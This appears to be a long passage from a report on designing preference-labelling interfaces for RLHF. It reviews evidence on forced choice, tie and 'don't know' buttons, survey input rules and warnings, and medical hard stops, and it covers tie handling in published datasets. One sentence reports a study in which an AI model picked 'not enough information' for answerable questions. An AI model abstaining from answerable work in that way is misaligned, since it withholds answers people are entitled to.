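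People had a reason to answer honestly when they could say "don't know". The researchers told them that an algorithm would learn from their answers, ignoring any pair marked "don't know", and then choose a gamble for them.

About 39% of participants used "don't know" at least once, but it made up only about 3% of answers, and ties made up 4.5%. People seemed to understand the difference between the two, because when a gamble appeared beside an identical copy, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In ordinary pairs, ties tended to involve similar gambles, while "don't know" was more common when the payouts were very different. This fits Flanigan and Si's distinction between indifference and inner conflict.

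Nielsen and Rigotti found that cycles and other violations of a consistent ranking were far more common when people had to choose. Ties and indecision could explain about a third of those violations. When people could say "don't know" but stated a clear preference instead, they later reversed 14% of those preferences. A tie button would not have prevented those reversals, because people already had that option and didn't use it.

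Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports a similar result from an experiment on why people sometimes choose a mixture of two options instead of one. Random variation in people's choices explained most of this mixing, and an inability to rank the options explained only a small part.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice probably reflects people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments, but they expect it to do worse when the options are more complex. Two long answers to a medical question are more complex than two gambles with two payouts each. When the researchers hid some of the payouts behind deliberately confusing formulas, about half the participants said they didn't know which gamble they preferred.

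### Guesses that beat chance

The strongest argument for forcing a choice comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Someone who feels unable to tell two images apart may still have perceived a slight difference, and a guess can reveal it. A "not sure" button also makes the data depend on personality, since a cautious person may press it more often than a bold person with equally good eyesight.

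*Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) traces the argument over whether to force people to choose back to Gustav Fechner, who developed the forced-choice method in the 19th century. Fechner let people say they were undecided and split those answers evenly between the two options. About a century later, signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people detect faint signals, discredited this practice.

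To test the "not sure" button against known answers, Jenadeleh and colleagues showed pairs of dot pictures to 254 online workers and asked which had more dots. One picture had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each worker judged 40 pairs with the button and 40 without it, in random order. The researchers dropped 19 workers who failed several very easy questions or skipped too many. The remaining 235 gave these answers:

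| Answer | Had to choose | Could say "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.7% | 65.3% |
| Wrong | 28.3% | 24.7% |
| Not sure | – | 10.0% |

If the button changed nothing else, forcing a choice turned 931 "not sure" answers into 603 correct answers and 328 wrong ones. The guesses would then have been right about 65% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. With this much data, the true figure could plausibly be from 52% to 77%, even if the answers were independent.

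A guess that is right 65% of the time carries about 9% as much information as a label that is always right, by the (1 − 2s)² formula for flipped labels. That is a little under half the information in a typical answer from this experiment.

Jenadeleh and colleagues still recommend the "not sure" button. When they split the unsure answers evenly, as Fechner had, the share of correct answers followed the number of dots slightly more closely, with a correlation of 0.87 instead of 0.83. The margins of error on the two correlations overlap, so the improvement may be small. The standard curve for this kind of data also fitted better. Workers found the task slightly less mentally demanding with the button, though their overall workload scores did not differ significantly.

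Splitting the answers evenly also understates people's accuracy if their guesses would have been 65% correct. The researchers estimated that people needed 25 extra dots to answer correctly 75% of the time when forced to choose, and 27 when they had the button. Treating weak perceptions as coin tosses probably explains at least part of the difference, because it would make people's eyesight look worse.

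Two earlier studies that Jenadeleh and colleagues describe also support letting people say they're unsure. Kaernbach (2001) had six people listen for a faint tone in noise, and found that an unsure option didn't reduce reliability and slightly improved efficiency. Punch and colleagues (2001) found that people comparing hearing aids gave more repeatable answers when they could say they weren't sure. The hearing-aid study is closer to RLHF because participants reported what they preferred rather than what they could detect.

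Forced choice did well against rating scales in two studies of image quality. Mantiuk and colleagues (2012) compared four ways of judging image quality and found that forced choice between pairs gave the least variable results and took the least time. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), people picked the uncompressed version of an image over the compressed one 66.8% of the time, while a rating scale was worse at detecting such small differences. These results support asking people to compare two things, but they don't show that removing a "not sure" button improves the comparison.

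### Using the button to avoid work

An option to defer can also attract people who could have answered. In the first headset experiment, 58 people, or 39% of those who had the option, deferred when offered a single headset, even though they had no hard choice to avoid and deferring could cost them money. A paid rater who loses nothing by skipping might do so even more often.

On the other hand, Nielsen and Rigotti's participants did not seem to use "don't know" as a shortcut. It was their slowest answer, averaging 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8 for a clear preference, although the difference fell just short of significance. When asked why they had used it, 75% said they hadn't known which gamble they preferred. Participants had a financial reason to answer when they could, which raters paid by the task may not have.

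The same trade-off appears in language models, which developers sometimes use as raters. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that a "not enough information" option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify unanswerable questions about preferences, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose it for answerable ones.

To discourage lazy skipping, the developer could make "can't decide" take the same effort as any other answer. The screen could keep every button, including that one, inactive until the rater has opened both responses. This would be safer than making skipping harder, for example by requiring a written reason, because the emissions experiment suggests that honest raters might then guess to avoid the typing. The developer could also look at raters who choose "can't decide" far more often than others do on the same pairs.

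### Choices that people don't want to make

People can also hesitate because they dislike both outcomes, even when they see the difference between the options clearly. Flanigan and Si analysed kidney-allocation interviews by Keswani and colleagues. In one, a participant had to choose between a patient who would live for 10 more years and had a dependent, and a patient who would live for 20 more years and had none. The participant pointed out that 10 years could mean a parent left behind a young adult rather than a child, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

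More time or a clearer screen might not help people make this choice. Flanigan and Si report that in kidney-allocation experiments by McElfresh and colleagues (2021), people often used an indecision option when they had one. Rosas and colleagues (2019) asked people about dilemmas that involved sacrificing someone, and many reported feeling conflicted as they made each judgement.

These studies show that people will report indecision, but they don't show that the remaining answers become more accurate. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, and a person may give the same answer every time and still feel torn. The case for recording indecision is partly about honesty because, as Flanigan and Si point out, a forced answer makes a reluctant choice look like a firm endorsement. If a developer uses such answers to decide how an AI system should handle end-of-life questions, many undecided raters will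 appear in the data to have settled views.

### When a forced answer is worth having

Forcing a choice is most useful when the options differ in one respect that the rater can perceive, even faintly. The dot pictures met this condition. Two translations of the same sentence might too, if one sounds slightly wrong to a fluent speaker who can't say why. Each guess contains little information, but guesses from many people can reveal the difference if their errors are independent.

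Forcing a choice is least useful when the rater lacks the relevant knowledge or finds each answer better in a different way. A rater who doesn't know the tax rule that two answers discuss has not even a faint sense of which is correct, and may judge by how confident or long the answers are instead.

You can't tell from the labels alone whether a lean in forced guesses is useful or a bias. In the dot experiment, the lean was useful because 65% of the guesses were right. If 65% of forced guesses went to the longer of two equally good responses, the lean would be a bias.

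A developer can test whether forced guesses are better than chance by keeping the "can't decide" button and sometimes asking people who press it, "If you had to choose, which would it be?" The software should store these answers separately from ordinary preferences. On pairs with known answers, about 85 independent follow-ups would usually be enough to tell guesses that are right 65% of the time from coin tosses. On other pairs, the developer could check whether the guesses favour longer responses more than firm choices do.

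Asking for a guess after only a small random share of undecided answers would give raters little reason to avoid the undecided button. If the guesses beat chance, the developer can count them as weak votes. Otherwise, the developer can keep the original answers as ties or indecision, without having forced any rater to invent a preference to continue.

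## Trials of blocking and warning in surveys, data entry and medicine

Researchers have run controlled experiments on input rules, warnings and blocks in online surveys, clinic records and hospital prescriptions. In some of these experiments, they knew the right answers, so they could check whether an entry that met the form's rules was also true.

### Copying a date

In *Working towards Usable Forms on the World Wide Web*, Bargas-Avila, Brenzikofer and colleagues (2011) asked 172 people to copy dates such as 17.05.1957 into six kinds of form field as fast as they could. They counted format errors, such as writing 5 instead of 05 for May, separately from wrong dates.

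| Field | Wrong format | Wrong date | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate text boxes | 18.5% | 3.0% | 3.7 seconds |
| One text box, format shown to its left | 22.3% | 1.6% | 3.6 seconds |
| One text box, format shown inside until overwritten | 22.3% | 1.7% | 4.2 seconds |
| One text box, format shown inside until clicked | 25.7% | 1.9% | 3.4 seconds |
| Drop-down menus | 0% | 2.1% | 6.9 seconds |
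| Pop-up calendar | 0% | 18.3% | 5.0 seconds |

The menus and the calendar both made format errors impossible. The menus took nearly twice as long to use as most of the text boxes, and people entered about as many wrong dates with the menus as with the text boxes. People entered the wrong date 18% of the time with the calendar.

That is a bad trade-off because format errors are often easy to repair. Software can convert 17.5.1957 automatically, but a wrong date in a valid format looks like any other date. The calendar might work better in ordinary use, since these participants were hurrying and getting back to 1957 takes many clicks.

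The buttons on a labelling screen already prevent most format errors, so stricter input rules would prevent few more. The remaining errors are more like the wrong dates, because they are valid entries that don't match what the rater meant.

*Designing Input Fields for Non-Narrative Open-Ended Responses in Web Surveys* reports more experiments with dates and amounts of money. Templates that guided the format produced more well-formed currency amounts. For dates, separate boxes worked better than a single box, and drop-down menus reduced badly formed answers further. The menus saved time when the list was short, as with months, but took slightly longer for full birth dates. These results measure only whether answers were well formed, so a wrong birthday in the right format would have counted as a good answer.

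### Entering the same thing twice

A form can also ask for an entry twice and refuse to continue until the two match. eHealth Africa's *Project DESTINI* (2017) tested this by having data collectors enter mock vaccination dates on phones and tablets, using three kinds of date field, with and without double entry. Of the 12 combinations, radio buttons with double entry on a phone had the lowest average error rate, at 2.7%. That low rate is probably partly luck, because it is the best of 12 results, and error rates varied considerably between participants.

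Double entry could work for preference labels because it doesn't require knowing in advance which response is better. Suppose a rater clicks A and then has to confirm which response they chose, with the buttons in the opposite order. If each click has a 2% chance of being a slip, both will be wrong about once in 2,500 labels. By the earlier calculation, the second click would be worth the time if it added less than five seconds to a one-minute comparison.

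The interface should have raters re-enter their decision, not judge the pair again. Otherwise, a rater who wavers over a close pair would have to keep answering until two answers happened to match. Like any confirmation step, double entry does not catch misjudgements.

### Picking a name from a list

Prescription drug names are hard to spell, so a survey designer might make people choose from a list. *Helping Respondents Provide Good Answers in Web Surveys* (Couper and Zhang, 2016) tested this in three randomised experiments. In the largest, 4,632 older Americans named the drugs they were taking by typing in a text box, choosing from a drop-down menu of more than 11,000 drugs, or using a lookup box that narrowed the list as they typed.

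| First drug named | Text box | Drop-down menu | Lookup box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software could match the answer to a drug | 57% | 85% | 86% |
| Usable after human coders had helped | 88% | 88% | 91% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 121 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Name began with A or a number | 12% | 34% | 11% |

The lists made the answers much easier for software to process. But human coders could work out most of the misspelled and incomplete names typed into the text box, so the three methods produced similar amounts of usable data. The menu mainly moved work from the survey's staff to the people answering.

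The menu also changed the answers. More than 90% of people using it scrolled through the list without typing anything, and a third of them reported a first drug from the top of the list. Some of this may be harmless, since a person who takes several drugs might have named the easiest one to find first. But people using the menu were also less likely to report drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol, and their answers were less consistent with what they had said elsewhere in the survey. For blood pressure drugs, the correlation was 0.55 with the menu and 0.67 with the text box. Couper and Zhang found no such difference for several other classes of drug, but the menu probably produced some valid but false answers.

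In their first experiment, about 15% of people quit the survey at the drug questions when they had to use either kind of list, compared with 3% of those with a text box. The researchers then updated the list, removed duplicates and excess detail, and stopped printing it in capitals. In the second experiment, only about 1% of people quit with each of the three methods. Testing a poorly designed constraint can therefore make constraints in general look worse than they are.

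The largest experiment also had a text box for people who chose "other drug not listed". Of the 51 people who chose that option from the menu for their first drug, 41% typed a name that was on the list. Without the text box, the researchers would have lost those answers.

A list works for drugs because someone can compile nearly all the valid names in advance. A labelling screen needs a much shorter list, perhaps A, B, "equally good" and "can't tell", so raters have little to search through, but they may still favour whichever option is easiest to reach. Separate buttons are safer than a menu, since *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites research that drop-down lists cause more accidental selections. If a developer uses a menu, *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* advises against showing the first option by default, because it can lead people towards that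 answer.

### Totals that have to reach 100%

Some survey forms display a running total to help people enter percentages that add up to 100. Wells and DiSogra (2011), in *How the Order of Response Options in a Running Tally Can Affect …*, tested whether answers on such forms still depended on which option came first. They asked 2,098 people how much of their television viewing took place in the morning, afternoon and evening, and rotated the order so that each period came first for about a third of them.

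If order had no effect, the period that came first should have received 33.3% on average. On weekdays it received 34.6%, the second 33.1% and the third 32.3%. The differences were not statistically significant, nor were those in a follow-up with 524 people.

Wells and DiSogra suggest that people found the question easy because watching television is a habit. Many gave round numbers such as 30, 30 and 40. Someone with no clear idea of the answer might be more easily swayed by the order. The experiment also had no group without a running total and no record of what people watched, so it can't show whether the total made the answers more accurate.

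The total can reveal an arithmetic error because the three periods cover the whole day. Preference labels have no natural total to check against. A developer could ask raters to divide 100 points between two responses, but a rater who thinks both are excellent would enter the same 50 and 50 as one who thinks both are terrible.

Rotating the options is easier to apply to labelling. If software randomly decides which response appears on the left, labellers with no bias towards one side should choose the left-hand response about half the time. A developer can therefore measure such a bias without knowing which responses are better.

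### Telling people they answered too fast

A warning after a fast answer, unlike a minimum reading time, preserves the record of how long the person took. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, tested such warnings in six randomised comparisons. They counted an answer as too fast if it took less than 350 milliseconds per word of the question, or 3.5 seconds for a ten-word question. People in the warning groups who answered too fast saw a message that began "You seem to have responded very quickly" and offered a chance to reconsider.

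Without warnings, between 37% and 85% of people answered at least one of seven test questions too fast. Among people who did so, those who received warnings answered 10% to 24% fewer questions too fast. A single warning worked about as well as a warning every time. Few people quit, but in one experiment seven people who received repeated warnings did, compared with none who received no warnings.

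Slowing down did not reliably make people more accurate. One experiment used simple arithmetic questions, such as how many people in 100 would get a disease if the chance was 10%. Among people who had answered too fast at least once, 22.6% of those who were warned got at least six of the seven questions right, compared with 22.0% of those who were not.

Conrad and colleagues point to people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, whose success rate was 22% with warnings and 16% without. They argue that the questions were neither too easy nor too hard for this group. People with less education and people with more both did slightly worse with warnings, though not significantly. Testing three groups separately gives about a one in seven chance of at least one "significant" difference even if the warnings do nothing, so the overall result is probably more reliable.

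The researchers also measured straightlining, giving the same answer on every line of a grid of questions. Warnings reduced the share of people who did this from 12.8% to 9.5% in one experiment, but had no significant effect in the other three that measured it.

Asking people at the start to commit to reading carefully also helped. Almost everyone agreed, and they answered an average of 2.0 questions too fast, compared with 2.4 for people who saw a thank-you message instead. Among college graduates, 39% of those who made the commitment did well on the arithmetic, compared with 27% of the others. Of the people who made the commitment and were also in the warning group, 6% straightlined, about half the rate in the other groups. An RLHF developer could ask labellers for the same commitment with one extra click per session.

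People need time to read AI responses, so speeding is recognisable there too, but a developer could not simply copy the threshold. At 350 milliseconds per word, a rater would get a warning for spending less than 140 seconds on two 200-word responses. Conrad and colleagues cite a typical reading speed for American college students of about 215 milliseconds per word, so a typical student could read every word once in 86 seconds and still get a warning.

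A careless rater may respond to a warning by just waiting a little longer before clicking, so the developer should keep the response times recorded before the first warning.

The timing of a message can also matter. Bargas-Avila and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people made more errors when messages appeared as soon as they left a faulty field than when messages appeared after they tried to submit the form. People ignored the early messages or closed them without reading them. Raters may therefore do better with messages at the end of a form, although Shingo wanted workers to notice errors immediately.

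### Asking again after a skipped question

A form can request a missing answer without requiring it. *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses* (Ghassim, 2025) tested such requests on 32,319 people in ten countries. People in the treatment group who tried to skip a question saw a message about it, and could then go back or confirm that they wanted to continue without answering.

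Few people in the control group skipped questions. The median question had a non-response rate of 2.7%, including "don't know" answers from the half of participants who had that button. The requests cut non-response by about a fifth on four of the six questions. Among people without a "don't know" button, the cuts ranged from 10% to 47%.

Ghassim concludes that the requests did not harm the quality of the answers, based on one factual question about the location of the International Monetary Fund's headquarters. The share of correct answers to that question didn't change significantly. But the requests affected fewer than one answer in a hundred, so even if every extra answer had been wrong, the share would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, so the test was too weak to show whether the extra answers were guesses.

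The other five questions were about interests and opinions, so Ghassim could not check those answers. Preference labels have the same problem. Ghassim also cites earlier researchers' warning that such messages can push people towards socially desirable answers.

Unlike a request, compulsory answering also takes answers from people who have just confirmed that they don't want to give one. On the four questions where the requests worked, these people would be about four-fifths of those who didn't answer. Some may be lazy, but the group probably also includes most of the people who have no opinion.

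Labelling software can detect an empty field as easily as survey software can. A message such as "You haven't chosen a response. Continue anyway?" would remind a rater who forgot to click and still let an undecided rater move on. The developer would have to accept some blank labels, but could count them and see which pairs they came from.

### Warnings matched to how unlikely an entry is

Fixed rules catch only impossible entries, such as a month numbered 13. Chen, Hellerstein and Parikh (2010) built a system called Usher to catch entries that are possible but improbable. Usher learns from completed forms how the answers depend on each other. For example, if nearly all of a clinic's patients with a particular diagnosis receive the same drug, a different drug on the next such patient's form may be a typing error.

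*Designing adaptive feedback for improving data entry accuracy* (2010) describes how Usher puts the least predictable questions first, because their answers help to predict the rest. Usher can then adapt the form before, during and after each entry. For instance, it can warn the clerk about an unlikely answer and let predictable ones through without interruption.

The researchers tested Usher with professional clerks and real patient data from six clinics in rural Uganda. According to Kerbow's (2011) blog summary, *Paper Reading #10*, Usher reduced error rates by 54% to 78% for radio buttons but had no significant effect on other kinds of field. Most labelling screens also use radio buttons.

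A reward model could play the same role in preference labelling. It already gives a probability for each choice, so the screen could ask raters to confirm choices that it considers unlikely. Suppose the reward model is accurate, 2% of clicks are slips, and the screen shows a warning whenever a rater picks the lower-scoring response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the share of those warnings that would catch a slip:

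| Reward gap | Raters who really prefer the lower-scoring response | Warnings that catch a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 13% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 75% |

At a gap of 1, 19 out of 20 warnings would follow an honest choice. Most warnings would follow a mistake only once the gap reached about 4, where nearly everyone prefers the same response.

The reward model will sometimes be wrong, and its warnings could then do harm. If it overrates long answers, raters who prefer short ones will get warnings, and some will change their labels. Surprising labels also have the strongest effect in training, so the warnings would discourage the labels that could correct the model. A clinic has less of this problem because a patient's age or diagnosis is a fact that a clerk can look up.

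A developer could reduce the pressure on raters by showing a message that neutrally restates their choice, and by also showing it for a random sample of expected choices. If the message appeared only after unlikely choices, raters would soon learn that it meant the model had predicted a different choice.

### A drug order that doctors could not complete

Hospitals use software to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but doctors often ignore the warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, and a review that found many alerts were not clinically relevant. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attribute the modest results of earlier alert systems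 to clinicians' low response to them.

Strom's group also tested something close to an absolute block. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding when a patient takes it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two alerts for this combination. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, one group saw an ordinary pop-up that they could easily override, while the other group could not continue with the order unless they called the pharmacy.

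Penn Medicine reports that clinicians dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of the near-absolute blocks and 13.5% of the ordinary warnings. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocking group had not received a drug when they needed it. None were harmed, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days.

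The 194 near-absolute blocks stopped about 85 more orders than ordinary warnings would have. This doesn't show that patients were better off, because the trial mainly measured whether clinicians followed the rule, not how many patients bled. The rule was sound, but it didn't account for how urgently a particular patient needed the drug.

Pharmacists could recognise the dangerous combination because earlier research had established the interaction. Developers can identify a wrong preference label in the same way only when they already know that a response is unacceptable, for example because it is empty. An automatic check can usually remove such a response before a rater sees it.

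The hospital researchers found the delays because they were monitoring patients. A rater whose honest answer is blocked can choose the other response, and nobody would notice the problem. If a labelling screen blocks anything beyond plainly malformed entries, it should therefore have an equivalent of the call to the pharmacy, such as a button that sends the pair and the rater's intended answer to a supervisor.

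Reviews of medical alerts give mixed support for interrupting people. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that only alerts that interrupt the clinician had support from randomised trials. Studies of passive alerts were all positive, but none was randomised. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reviewed 28 studies of alerts meant to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments, and 12 had favourable results.

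Powers and colleagues reviewed absolute blocks, or "hard stops", in 2018. They advised that hospitals should test such blocks with users and check carefully for harm, as quoted by TechTarget. In one study they reviewed, clinicians accepted the blocks well, probably because the blocks rarely appeared.

In the warfarin trial, alerts appeared on about 4% of prescriptions for the two drugs. A rule against cyclic rankings would interrupt a rater much more often. The careful rater in the earlier example, who never slipped, would still produce a cycle in about 13% of triples, and every resulting interruption would be a false alarm.

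## What real preference datasets show

Developers who collect preference labels have to decide whether to let raters record a tie, skip a pair or reject both responses. Some have published which options they offered, how often raters used them, and how they handled those answers before training.

### Ties, skips and false answers

OpenAI let its labellers avoid naming a winner. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked several responses to each request. Screenshots in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* show a Skip button next to Submit. Labellers were to skip a request if they couldn't work out what the user wanted. If they understood the request but saw little difference in quality between responses, OpenAI encouraged them to record a tie.

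In the final evaluations, a tie could also mean that the labeller couldn't decide. When two responses were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers were instructed to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt someone, and to mark a tie if they couldn't tell which that was. A tie between two equally good poems would then look the same in the data as a tie between two pieces of bad advice that a labeller couldn't compare.

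OpenAI dropped the ties before training its reward model. This loses less information when a labeller ranks several responses than when they compare only two. Suppose responses A and B tie, both beat C, and both lose to D. Without the tied pair, A and B still have identical records against C and D, which pulls their scores together. If the labeller had compared only A and B, dropping the tie would leave no data. Dropping ties can still remove many pairs from a ranking. If a labeller sorts nine responses into three tied groups of three, 27 of the 36 pairs are usable.

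The volunteers who built OpenAssistant ranked replies in a drag-and-drop list that didn't allow ties. But Kilcher and colleagues also let them mark all the replies as factually incorrect, so the data could show when even the top-ranked reply was false.

The project's guidelines told volunteers rating a single reply to skip it if they couldn't determine whether it was valid. The ranking guidelines didn't include this advice, although someone who can't check one reply will usually struggle to check three.

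OpenAssistant also used skips to find faulty items. When more than 25 people declined to reply to the same message, the software halted that conversation. Forcing them to reply would have produced poor replies and removed the evidence of a problem with the message.

### Forced winners with grades of strength

Other developers made raters name a winner every time but let them say how much better it was. Anthropic's early eight-point scale worked this way, as did the labelling for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. Meta's raters chose a response and then graded their preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest grade covers both ties and indecision, but the dataset still records a winner.

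Preference-strength grades can recover some of the information lost in a forced choice. If a developer keeps these grades and not only the winner, the developer can treat the weakest preferences as ties, give them less weight in training, or check whether they favour longer responses more than the strong preferences do.

### Questions that users can ignore

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback buttons as they stood in May 2023 and surveyed 526 users. Users could give a response a thumbs up or down and add a comment. If they asked for a new response, they could say whether it was better, worse or the same.

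Cooper and Zafiroglu use a framework in which an interface can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. ChatGPT requested a comparison but did not demand one, so a user with no opinion could ignore the question. That avoids forced guesses, but the feedback comes only from people who care enough to answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the buttons encouraged simple, frequent feedback about performance and discouraged discussion among users.

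Interpreting tie rates also requires knowing whether labellers were encouraged to record ties or only allowed to, because the same buttons could produce very different numbers of ties under different instructions. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labellers to record ties, while the instructions for the robot clips in *Residual Reward Models* discouraged them.

### Opposite choices in 2026

Two papers from 2026 show how much labelling practice can differ. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied whether misleading hints turn an AI system's correct answers into wrong ones. They used software to score the answers, then asked people with science or engineering degrees to check whether they agreed with the software. For each pair of responses, annotators could choose A, B, "tie", or "both bad / cannot judge", and the instructions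 explicitly allowed ties.

Annotators marked 36.5% of 1,500 pairs as ties and 8.3% as "both bad / cannot judge". A forced choice would have made them pick a winner in the roughly 670 pairs where they recorded no preference.

Most of these ties were probably accurate. When the researchers counted "both bad / cannot judge" as a tie, people and software agreed on 94.9% of pairs. Agreement was 97% or higher when annotators judged single responses, but 88% when they compared several responses from each system at once. The annotators could see the correct answer, which made the task much easier than judging poems. The study checked automatic scoring, and nobody used its labels to train a reward model.

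Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, made the opposite choice for AI judges, which are language models that rate other models' responses. They told the judge to give a number from 0 (A is far superior) to 6 (B is far superior) but banned 3, the midpoint. If the responses were very close, the judge had to choose 2 or 4. They also told it that any output other than an allowed number would be rejected.

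The ban suited the researchers because they were comparing the judges with human labels that never included ties. It would be riskier in training data, where forcing AI judges to choose hides ties, just as forcing people to choose does.

Telling a model not to answer 3 also doesn't prevent it from doing so. The check comes after the model has responded, so it is closer to inspection than to mistake-proofing. Zhao and colleagues excluded a judge from a dataset if more than 10% of its outputs were missing or out of range.

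| Project | Answers available | What a rater could not express | What happened to ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Ranking with ties; skip | Whether a tie meant equality or indecision | OpenAI dropped them before training |
| OpenAssistant | Ranking; "all factually incorrect" | A tie | None to record |
| Anthropic's early work | Eight grades of preference | A tie | None to record |
| Llama 2 | A winner and four grades of strength | A tie without a winner | Raters could record them only as weak wins |
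| Sun and colleagues (checking software) | A, B, tie, "both bad / cannot judge" | Whether both were bad or the pair was impossible to judge | Each system got half a win |
| Zhao and colleagues (AI judges) | Six grades of preference | A tie | The rules made them invalid |

### Where ties occur in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better answer or for a tie. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of systems with at least 200 votes that named a winner. He compared each pair's share of ties with its margin, how far the winner's share of those votes exceeded 50%.

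The median pair of systems had a tie rate of 11.4%. Among pairs with a margin of 10 percentage points or less, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Ties were more common when the systems were close, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and margin across all pairs.

This is some evidence that visitors used the tie button honestly. They didn't know which systems they were comparing, so if they had chosen ties only to avoid reading, the tie rate would be about the same for mismatched pairs as for close ones. Some visitors could still have chosen ties for that reason, and the figure for close pairs may rest on very few cases. Lee's main analysis had only 34 pairs of systems, six of them close.

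Nor can anyone check individual ties against a second opinion. For any given pair of systems, almost every vote concerned a different question.

Zhao and colleagues took some of their test cases from this website. If their software counted a 3, which records a tie, as out of range, a judge with the median tie rate of 11.4% would have exceeded their 10% limit.

### What dropping ties does to a result

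Suppose 100 visitors compare two systems, and 45 prefer A, 34 prefer B, and 21 record a tie. If an analyst drops the ties, A wins 57% of the remaining votes. If the analyst instead counts each tie as half a vote for each system, A wins 55.5%, so dropping the ties makes A's lead look larger.

It also makes the lead look easier to detect. Lee estimates how many votes it takes to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

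votes needed ≈ 2.63 / margin²

The margin is a fraction here, so 7 points is 0.07. Lee tested how different ways of counting ties affect the 10th-percentile margin, which is larger than the margin for only a tenth of pairs. Counting ties as half votes reduced this margin from 13.3 to 10.5 points and raised the number of votes needed by about 60%. His main table gives 8.2 points for the same percentile, so the proportional change is more informative than the exact figures.

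The 60% partly reflects the formula, which treats half votes as if they varied as much as whole ones. In fact, ties add less random scatter than wins and losses do. The example with 45, 34 and 21 votes separates the two effects:

| What the analyst counts | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Only votes that name a winner | 540 |
| All votes, with a tie button | 690 |
| All votes, without a tie button, if ties become coin tosses | 870 |

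An analyst who drops ties needs 540 votes that name a winner, but has to collect about 690 to get them. Counting ties as half votes, with the variance calculated correctly, also takes about 690. Dropping ties therefore doesn't make it harder to find out which system is better. It is a mistake, though, to report the larger margin that results from dropping ties as if it applied to all voters, or to plan for only 540 votes.

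### Datasets that never offered a tie

If the site had no tie button and the 21 undecided visitors tossed a coin, it would need about 870 votes instead of 690, or 27% more (last row of the table). At the median tie rate of 11.4%, it would need about 13% more.

Both figures are lower than the 50% in the earlier Rao–Kupper example, but higher than the 8.5% gain from catching every slip at a slip rate of 2%. The loss would be smaller if forced guesses were more accurate than chance, as they were with the dot pictures.

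For RLHF, the tie rate for close systems is probably the better guide. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often compare systems of very different quality, while RLHF raters usually compare responses from the same model or closely related ones. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data, for example, came from models that OpenAI had trained on written demonstrations. Even 21% may be too low for equally good responses, because two systems can win equally often and still give very different answers to a particular question.

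Forced votes could also give the wordier of two equally good systems a false lead. If 21.1% of visitors would record a tie, and 70% of them chose the longer answer instead, the wordier system would get 54.2% of the votes. That is 4.2 points above an even split, more than half the median margin of 7.2 points among the close pairs in Lee's main analysis.

Nobody can reliably find the missing ties afterwards, even with several labels per pair. A split of five votes to five could mean that ten people saw no difference, or that two groups of five strongly disagreed. The developer might safely ignore the first case, but the second may call for a system that adapts to different users.

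Even with a tie button, raters can still contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets.

### Judging RLHF by the standards of surveys

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF should meet standards similar to those for opinion polls, whose readers expect to know the question, the possible answers and how many people said "don't know". Their reason is that RLHF also collects people's judgements, filters them and combines them into a result. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, since the result affects what an AI system will and won't produce.

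Their paper examines OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. They conclude that current RLHF falls short of survey standards in four areas: construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to), defining the population, combining answers, and interpreting the result. They also find that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether deployed systems reflect a range of views.

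InstructGPT illustrates the first concern. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A "better" response therefore meant different things at different stages of the project, and someone with only the rankings would not know this.

For this project, OpenAI selected its labellers partly for how well they agreed with researchers on sensitive content and on comparisons between responses. This is a sensible way to find people who will follow the instructions, but it also removes some people who honestly disagree, so high agreement among the remaining labellers is weak evidence that the public would agree too.

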